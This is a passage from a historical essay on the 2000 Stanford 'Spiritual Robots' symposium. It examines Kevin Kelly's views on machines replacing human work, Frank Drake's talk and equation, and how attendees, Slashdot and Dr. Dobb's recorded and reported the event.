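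He is right that many minds can't be ranked. If a squirrel scores 9 for remembering acorns and 1 for planning, and you score 3 and 8, neither of you is simply smarter. But a machine that scored 10 on both would clearly be smarter than you, and adding more dimensions doesn't change that. A machine also wouldn't need to be better on every dimension to be dangerous. Being better than people at planning, persuasion and engineering might be enough.

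In *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply on Princeton's CITP Blog, the writer found Kelly's case unconvincing and thought it almost certain that machine intelligence would eventually surpass ours. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* adds that the trade-offs that limit evolved minds need not limit artificial ones. For instance, a human brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts, while a data centre has neither constraint.

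### A million specialists

The last word Kelly discussed was "will". He said that technology has its own agenda, and asked what it "wants". This is easiest to understand as a claim about the direction technology tends to take. Chips got smaller, for example, because smaller chips were cheaper and faster, and companies could sell more of them. Kelly said that technology gets smaller (Moore's law), gets faster (Kurzweil's law), and comes to do whatever humans do, which he called "Kelly's Law". He admitted that there was no good theory of these tendencies, which made it "very hard to answer" whether the things the speakers had described would happen, though about two minutes later he answered "no way".

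Kelly's law is also the biggest problem for his own argument. He expected technology to do everything people do, "not as a single species, but as a million different species". As Linksvayer understood him, machines would fill many specialised niches, including some that people had filled, but no machine would completely replace humans. Even if no single machine could do so, all of them together might.

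Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of paid work, and each year specialised machines take over 5 per cent of the kinds that people still do. After a century, people would be left with about six, even though every machine would still be as narrow as a calculator. New kinds of work would appear, but under Kelly's law technology would move into those too.

Something like this happened to horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. No single machine did everything a horse could do, but tractors took over the ploughing, lorries took over the hauling, and cars and buses carried the passengers. Horses survived and kept a few uses, such as racing, but people stopped breeding so many once they no longer needed horses for work.

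Unlike horses, people can own machines, vote and tax the machines' output, and they are not bred for their labour. They could therefore lose all paid work without dying out. Kelly thought losing that work would be "a great liberation", and that people would do "anything we want to do". They would need an income from something other than work, and he didn't say where it would come from. The comparison with species can't settle whether many specialised machines would free people or push them aside, because that depends mostly on who owns and controls the machines.

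### What Kelly changed later

In the essay, Kelly calls replacement "unlikely" and leaves out "no way". He keeps Kelly's law but adds that people don't have to give in to everything technology "wants", and he denies that robots will be able to do everything humans do, or even want to. He says people will build them mostly for jobs that people dislike. This makes his argument more consistent, but only by weakening the law, since the tendency to do whatever humans do now excludes some of what they do.

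He also argues that robots will value humans, just as humans find "tremendous value in other creatures". But being valued does not guarantee being treated well. The animals that people find most valuable in practice are cattle, pigs and chickens, and few people would want to live as those billions of animals do.

In *The Handoff to Bots*, Kelly (2025) accepts far more replacement than he did at the symposium. He expects the world's population to start falling perhaps as early as 2040, and keep falling towards zero unless something reverses the trend. Machines would take over the productive economy, and most of what they made would go to other machines. People would make art, explore, have meals with friends and sit with the sick. He still insists that "we are not replacing existing humans with bots", since the machines would replace people who were never going to be born.

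This is surprisingly close to the kind of extinction he described at Stanford, in which a species declines through internal troubles and others take its place. Kelly says that humans would remain the main beneficiaries, but he gives little reason to expect an economy run by and for machines to keep serving a shrinking number of people. In *From Work to What?*, Schaefer (2025), a marketing writer who follows Kelly's work closely, wrote that the combination of falling population and machine workers seemed "calamitous". In *When AIs become consumers*, Rushkoff imagines a similar economy in which people "are not required", but he welcomes it as freeing them from an economy that had exploited them.

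### Drake's hamburgers and telescopes

Kelly had told the audience that Drake would talk about contact with extraterrestrials. According to Kaplan's notes, in Ceptual Institute's collection, Drake said that radio telescopes had for many years cost about as much per pound as hamburger, while electronics kept getting cheaper. Astronomers were starting to build many small dishes and connect them electronically to work as one powerful telescope for this reason.

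Small dishes save money because a dish's weight grows faster than its collecting area. A dish twice as wide collects four times as much signal, but it also has to be deeper and stiffer, so it weighs roughly eight times as much. By that rule, a hundred dishes ten metres wide collect as much as one dish 100 metres wide and weigh a tenth as much. If dishes are priced by the pound, like hamburger, they also cost a tenth as much. But a hundred dishes need a hundred receivers and a lot of computing to combine their signals, so the plan makes sense only when electronics are cheap. The SETI Institute was planning such an array at the time. It hoped for 350 dishes and began observing with 42 in 2007.

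According to the Ceptual Institute attendee, Drake also said that search technology needed to improve only a thousandfold to monitor the whole sky over a broad range of frequencies. That improvement would take about ten doublings, or fifteen years at one doubling every eighteen months, if electronics were the only limit. He said researchers were studying other ways aliens might send messages, including holographic ones.

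Linksvayer called Drake "mildly boring". He recalled a joke about judging aliens' intelligence by the size of their radio telescopes. The joke is close to SETI's actual test of high intelligence, which, according to the Caltech magazine Engineering & Science, is simply the ability to build radio equipment. The test is practical because astronomers can't detect other signs of intelligence, such as poetry, from a hundred light years away. A machine could pass it as easily as an animal.

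### The equation in the cartoon

Drake showed a cartoon of an alien standing next to him at a blackboard and correcting his famous equation by deleting a factor of 0.2. He had first written the equation on a real blackboard on 1 November 1961, as Science News' *The Drake Equation Turns 50* recounts. It estimates N, the number of civilisations in our galaxy that we could detect, by multiplying seven factors:

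N = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

The values in the last column are invented to show how it works.

| Factor | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R | New stars formed per year | 10 |
| f_p | Fraction of stars with planets | 0.5 |
| n_e | Planets suitable for life, per star with planets | 1 |
| f_l | Fraction of those where life begins | 1 |
| f_i | Fraction of those where intelligence evolves | 0.2 |
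| f_c | Fraction of those that send detectable signals | 0.5 |
| L | Years for which a civilisation stays detectable | 10,000 |

These values give 5,000 civilisations. The attendee didn't record which factor the alien at the blackboard deleted. If it was the 0.2, because the alien knows that intelligence always evolves wherever life does, the answer rises fivefold to 25,000.

Astronomers have measured the first factor fairly well and learned a lot about planets since 1961, but the last four factors are still mostly guesses. Drake was optimistic about them. *Search for extraterrestrial intelligence subject of public lecture*, the Stanford News Service announcement of a talk he gave there in 1998, presents intelligent life on Earth as the result of common processes that should have occurred in many planetary systems. Researchers had only one example of a civilisation to work from, and they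 still do. Shostak wrote in *Introduction*, a SETI Institute editorial, that well over half a century of searching had found no confirmed signal.

The equation is connected to the symposium through L. If Joy was right that civilisations tend to destroy themselves soon after inventing powerful technology, L might be only 200 years, and the example would give 100 civilisations instead of 5,000. If machines take over and keep transmitting for ten million years, it would give five million. Some of Drake's colleagues, including Seth Shostak, have argued that any intelligence astronomers detect is likely to be a machine.

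But no account reports Drake saying any of this at Stanford. Neither Kaplan nor Linksvayer connects his talk to whether robots would replace people, and the Slashdot summary doesn't mention him. The Ceptual Institute attendee suggested that the search for aliens and work on AI share "subtlety, efficient coding, and finesse", but this is vague and seems to be the attendee's own idea.

The organisers didn't explain why they had invited Drake either. The announcement Engelbart forwarded promises "experts in all the areas concerned", but astronomy isn't among the research areas it lists. The most likely reason is the one Kelly gave just before Drake spoke. The other speakers were proposing to build a mind nothing like ours, and Drake had spent forty years thinking about how to recognise one.

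### Joy on religious belief

Kelly expected the discovery of other minds to shake religion, but Joy seems to have thought science had already undermined it. When an audience member asked about spirituality, Joy mentioned a book, probably *Consilience* (1998), in which the biologist E. O. Wilson hinted that all beliefs, including spiritual ones, could be explained in physical terms. In Linksvayer's rough paraphrase, Joy then said of religious people that "the game's changed, they just haven't been told yet". According to the Ceptual Institute attendee, Joy also admitted that day to carrying a Bible for reference.

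A physical explanation of a belief doesn't show that the belief is false. Neuroscientists may one day explain how your brain comes to believe that two and two make four, and the belief will still be true. Wilson's idea is more helpful to Kurzweil, because if physical processes in the brain are enough to produce spiritual beliefs in people, it's harder to argue that a machine could never have them.

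## How the symposium was recorded and reported

Most of the evidence about the symposium comes from accounts that audience members wrote in the following days. The organisers videotaped the event, but full transcripts of only two talks, Moravec's and Kelly's, seem to survive.

### How people heard about it

The earliest announcement still online is by Natasha Vita-More, an artist and transhumanist, and dates from 19 March 2000 or earlier. She called the event the "Kurzweil/Moravec Symposium". Doug Jones, a rocket engineer, replied on the extropians list on 19 March that he might drive up from Mojave for it.

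On 25 March Chris Callison-Burch, who was helping to publicise the event, sent a notice to Slashdot, a technology news site whose readers supply and discuss the stories. The notice listed Kurzweil, Moravec and Joy as speakers. Readers posted 326 comments, and some readers doubted that the event was real. One thought that organisers of serious symposia didn't announce them like this, and saw no paper abstracts. The organisers had asked people who wanted a copy of the video to email "Chris" after 1 April, and the commenter suspected that "Chris" had set up an automatic reply telling them they had fallen for a joke.

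Over the next week, the news reached more mailing lists, including Foresight's and Engelbart's. On 31 March, Eugene Leitl sent the full announcement to the extropians and two other lists. Most of these lists served people who were already keen on advanced technology, which may be one reason the audience was friendlier to Merkle than to Joy.

### "700-800 in attendance"

The hall filled up, and the organisers showed the talks by live video in a second room. That room was packed too, according to the Slashdot summary. Its author saw men and women, old and young, and enjoyed the irony of microphones failing and lights dimming while the speakers discussed superhuman machines.

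The Ceptual Institute report, by an attendee, seems to be the only account that gives a number, putting the "overflow crowd" at 700 to 800. The attendee stayed in the same seat from 11 am to 5.30 pm, so the figure must include a guess, or somebody else's estimate, for the second room. It is plausible for a large lecture hall with an overflow room, and it fits Kurzweil's later memory of several hundred people. If it's right, the crowd was more than twice the size of the one at Indiana the year before.

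### Who wrote the accounts, and for whom

Four audience members wrote about the talks at some length. Foresight Institute's *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online* is a short notice from later that year.

| Account | Author | Date in 2000 | Readers | Speakers left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slashdot summary | "csy" | April | Programmers | Moravec, Kelly, Drake |
| Extropians post | Linksvayer | 4 April | Transhumanists | None |
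| Ceptual Institute report | "Jamie" | 5 April | Several lists on complexity | None |
| Notes in *Complexity Digest* | Kaplan | 8 April | Complexity researchers | None |
| Foresight Institute notice | Unsigned | After the webcast | Supporters of nanotechnology | Names all nine, but describes no talk |

"Csy" was a Slashdot username, and nobody seems to have connected it with a real name. The summary is enthusiastic but fairly even-handed. It's also the best source for short quotations from the talks that have no transcript, because csy usually put the speakers' words in quotation marks and kept his or her own opinions outside them. For example, csy quotes Joy arguing for restraint with the Roman maxim that to "always apply a Just Law rigidly would be the greatest injustice".

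Linksvayer was the most candid about what he had missed. He lost track of part of Kelly's talk because he was extremely thirsty, was "fuzzy on the details" of Koza's, and remembered most of the later discussion as "a blur". He meant to watch the webcast to check what Koza said. Even so, he recorded things the others left out. For example, Kurzweil told the audience that he was using genetic programming to simulate stock traders and that the successful programs recombined with each other. He didn't say whether they traded with real money.

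The Ceptual Institute attendee had more of an agenda. He or she cared about the nature of sentience, and complained that only one person in the audience had mentioned complexity all day. The attendee also invited Hofstadter to write for the Institute's website, but he declined, saying that he never got involved with anything to do with the internet. Nearly all the evidence about the symposium is now online. Kelly was friendlier, and wrote on 7 April to call the account "a worthy report". His reply doesn't confirm what the account says about him, because the attendee had praised him highly and then apologised for not remembering any specifics of his talk.

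Kaplan's notes, which he called "unofficial", are the driest of the four and cover all nine participants in roughly equal detail. Gottfried Mayer-Kress, who ran *Complexity Digest*, published only excerpts, with dots marking more than thirty cuts. A point missing from the excerpts may therefore have been in Kaplan's full notes.

The four accounts differ on the order of the speakers, how Hofstadter chose them, and whether Koza was encouraging or discouraging. These differences are mostly about facts. The writers disagreed much more openly about Joy and Merkle.

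### What the writers thought of Joy and Merkle

The Ceptual Institute attendee liked Joy best. The attendee's report describes him as "a humanist first and foremost", tall and "lincolnesque", and a sensible scientist who had seen technology cause havoc elsewhere. It calls Merkle "the most unabashed techno-industrialist", with a wry smile that hinted at secrets he would never reveal. The attendee thought Merkle had come to recruit people. When Merkle described a future in which every home would have a replicator like the ones in *Star Trek*, the attendee objected that this would wreck the existing economy, but the audience seemed to like the idea.

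Csy was also impressed by Joy, and came away sure that self-replicating machines would at least create serious new challenges.

Linksvayer came from the opposite side and agreed with Merkle about relinquishment. He thought Merkle was "right" and Joy "wrong", but found both annoying, Merkle extremely so. He accepted many of Joy's concerns but suspected him of scaremongering to become famous, and complained that he quoted too many famous people, especially Einstein. He considered Merkle a brilliant researcher but a "rotten public spokesperson" who made bad jokes instead of answering. He had formed the same opinion of Merkle at an earlier event, which may have made him quick to notice the jokes.

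Kaplan didn't judge either man, at least in the published excerpts. Neither did the Foresight Institute, which called the symposium "the best debate on machine intelligence seen in academia in years". Foresight had a reason to be generous, since Merkle was one of its own people, but it didn't claim in its notice that he won.

Writers with different sympathies agreed that Merkle handled Joy's questions badly, so he probably did. The Ceptual Institute attendee thought he dodged one, csy was embarrassed for him over another, and Linksvayer, who wanted him to win, was just as critical. Both csy and Linksvayer also noticed that Joy hadn't explained what relinquishment would involve, as did a third listener, who commented on Slashdot.

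Merkle did try to answer Joy, though his reasons may not have been good enough. Csy wrote that Merkle addressed Joy's claims "directly", and Kaplan took down three reasons Merkle gave against relinquishment. Linksvayer therefore went too far when he wrote that, apart from the jokes, Merkle "didn't even attempt to address Joy's points".

Few people in the hall seem to have shared the sympathy for Joy. According to the Ceptual Institute attendee, most of the audience treated his views as a nuisance. The Slashdot commenter who described the show of hands on nanotechnology heard several people call him "Kill Joy".

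### Dr. Dobb's and the webcast

The organisers did not originally plan a webcast. On the day before the symposium, Mike Steven, a member of the extropians list who lived in England, wrote that he was trying to persuade his employer to put it online. Callison-Burch had offered to supply the tape if someone else digitised and hosted it. Steven asked for volunteers in case his employer refused.

In the end, TechNetCast, a series of online audio and video programmes from the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, handled the webcast. It worked with the Stanford Channel, the university's television service. Steven (2000), in *Stanford Spiritual Robots Webcast*, reported on 27 May that the first part, Hofstadter's introduction, was finally available. The second was due a day or so later, but TechNetCast had postponed it to 30 June. Steven wondered whether the company saw too little public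 interest, and asked list members to post messages demanding the rest.

The delay was shorter than that. TechNetCast dated part 6, Kelly's talk, to 15 June. On 21 June, Tripathi (2000), in *spiritual robots replace us?*, told an academic mailing list that the talks by Kurzweil, Joy, Moravec, Holland and Kelly were online. Either TechNetCast changed its plans or Steven wrote "June" when he meant "May". The talks by Drake, Merkle and Koza and the panel discussion were still to come, and Tripathi gave 20, 22, 27 and 29 June as the next dates. The Stanford Channel was also selling videotapes.

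If TechNetCast kept to its timetable, the whole symposium was online by about the end of June 2000. The recordings were apparently still available in 2006, when Linksvayer put his old post on his blog with a pointer to them.

Not all of the recordings remained available online. Kelly's website has a copy of the TechNetCast page for his talk, apparently saved by 2010. The page originally offered the thirteen-minute talk as video in three qualities and as an MP3. By the time the page was saved, all three video links produced errors because the server couldn't find the files. The MP3 was still listed without an error, though the file may not have worked. The saved page includes the full transcript.

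A transcript of Moravec's talk is available at organism.earth, presumably made from one of the recordings. It includes his answers to several audience questions but not the questions. Transcripts of the other six talks, Hofstadter's introduction and the panel discussion don't seem to be available. This is a serious gap because the speakers questioned each other mainly in the panel discussion, where Linksvayer thought Kurzweil and Moravec were most insightful.

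More of the symposium may survive on private disks or on the tapes the Stanford Channel sold. According to the web page for a talk called *The Swine Before Perl*, Dr. Dobb's once lost the audio of another conference and couldn't find its backups. The speaker recovered the audio with two other people's help and put it online himself. Nobody seems to have done the same for the complete Stanford symposium.

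### Checking the accounts against the transcripts

Audience members' reports of the talks can be checked against the two transcripts. The worst mistake is the Ceptual Institute attendee's claim that computers ran at 10 MIPS and had to reach 1,000 MIPS to match living things. In the transcript of his talk, Moravec said that computers already ran at 1,000 MIPS and that this speed matched only a guppy.

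The attendee's report made human-level machines seem far too close. Its readers would think that computers needed to become a hundred times faster to match living things. On Moravec's scale, computers had matched one very small living thing and needed to become 100,000 times faster to match a person. If computing power doubles every year, as he believed, a hundredfold increase takes about seven years and a 100,000-fold increase takes about seventeen.

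Moravec called 1,000 MIPS "the bare minimum", by which he meant the minimum for a robot that could build a three-dimensional map of a room about once a second. Someone who heard "a thousand MIPS" and "minimum" close together, and then a comparison with an animal, could easily have combined them wrongly four days later.

As a summary of Moravec's talk, the attendee's report is also misleading about his tone and timetable. In it, Moravec expects robots to look after children, perform medical miracles and be our best friends, perhaps "even tomorrow morning". In the transcript, he talks mostly about vacuum cleaners and factory vehicles, and allows several decades for the rest. The attendee was partly making fun of how Moravec behaved in the later discussion, so the report isn't simply false.

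Kaplan's notes are right about the guppy and the 1,000 MIPS, but less reliable on Moravec's reply to Joy. Kaplan reports him saying that people must "discuss and work together" to avoid the bad consequences of technology, which sounds more like Holland. In his talk, Moravec said that people would have to decide how to use the new possibilities, but some of the sorting would happen by "trial and error". He expected the world to mobilise after a threat appeared. Perhaps he said something more cautious during the panel discussion, and Kaplan combined it with the talk.

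Kaplan and Linksvayer reported Kelly more accurately. Both correctly gave his main point, that there would be many kinds of machine mind and that none would replace humanity. Linksvayer also remembered the words "no way", but he recalled a graph with lots of little dots on it, whereas according to the transcript Kelly plotted his chart in the air.

The quotation marks in the Ceptual Institute report need care. The attendee gives Merkle a short speech about getting to the front line of research first, but admits to "paraphrasing". Another line, about "POWER in them thar techno-hills", is obviously a parody. In describing Holland, the attendee writes that talk of spiritual or even sentient machines was premature, then adds that Holland "didn't say those words, but his demeanor did". The attendee is open about this, but anyone who quoted only the first half would attribute to Holland an opinion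 he never expressed.

Somebody typed and edited the transcript of Kelly's talk, and it probably contains a harmless timing error. It gives the starting time of each section, and by those times he spoke about 200 words on "humanity" in 33 seconds, more than twice as fast as most people talk. That section probably began at 2:41, not 3:41, which would make his speed normal.

### The missing press

Peterson had told Foresight's members to "expect to see heavy press attendance", but no report of the symposium in a newspaper or general magazine, or on radio or television, has been found. Slashdot and Dr. Dobb's did cover it, Slashdot with a reader's summary and Dr. Dobb's with recordings.

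Joy himself got plenty of attention. A few days after the symposium, an Australian current affairs programme interviewed him and the roboticist Rodney Brooks by satellite. Damien Broderick, an Australian writer who had published a book on similar ideas three years earlier, watched the programme. He found Joy articulate and "impressively impassive", and was annoyed that the programme had not wanted to interview Broderick himself. His account describes coverage of Joy's warnings and doesn't mention any report on the Stanford meeting.

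Jaron Lanier's "One Half a Manifesto," an essay for Edge, also cites the *Wired* cover story rather than the symposium when it discusses Joy. Lanier describes Joy's fear as one of computers that become as powerful as brains, perhaps by 2020, and then learn to copy themselves and sweep humanity aside, although only one of Joy's three dangers depended on thinking machines.

Joy's article is the most likely reason for the lack of press coverage of the symposium. Journalists could read his argument in *Wired* and then telephone him, instead of sitting through four and a half hours of discussion on a Saturday. Technology reporters also had other news to cover that week. On the Monday after the symposium, a federal judge ruled that Microsoft had broken American competition law, and technology shares fell sharply.

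### How people remembered it

Kelly's essay on The Technium probably did more than any of the eyewitness accounts to keep the symposium in people's minds. He may have published it around 15 March 2006, which appears to be the date in the name of an image on the page. Kelly introduces the essay as the answer he gave at the symposium, but readers cannot tell how much he changed without the transcript. He lists Joy, Kurzweil, Moravec, Holland and himself as "among" the speakers, leaving out Drake, Merkle and Koza.

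In February 2008 a philosophy club's blog repeated Kelly's introduction almost word for word, with the same five names. The post did not mention that anybody had answered Joy on nanotechnology, or that Koza had measured how much computing his results required.

Linksvayer remembered the event fondly. In May 2006, shortly before the first Singularity Summit at Stanford, he wrote that he had seen twelve of its fourteen speakers before and that it would probably not be as much fun as Hofstadter's "similar" symposium six years earlier. In 2000, though, he had described the opening talks by Kurzweil and Moravec as "quite boring" and had disliked Joy's and Merkle's. He had also written that afterwards he lay in the sun in the empty engineering quad, looked up at the clouds and felt giddy.
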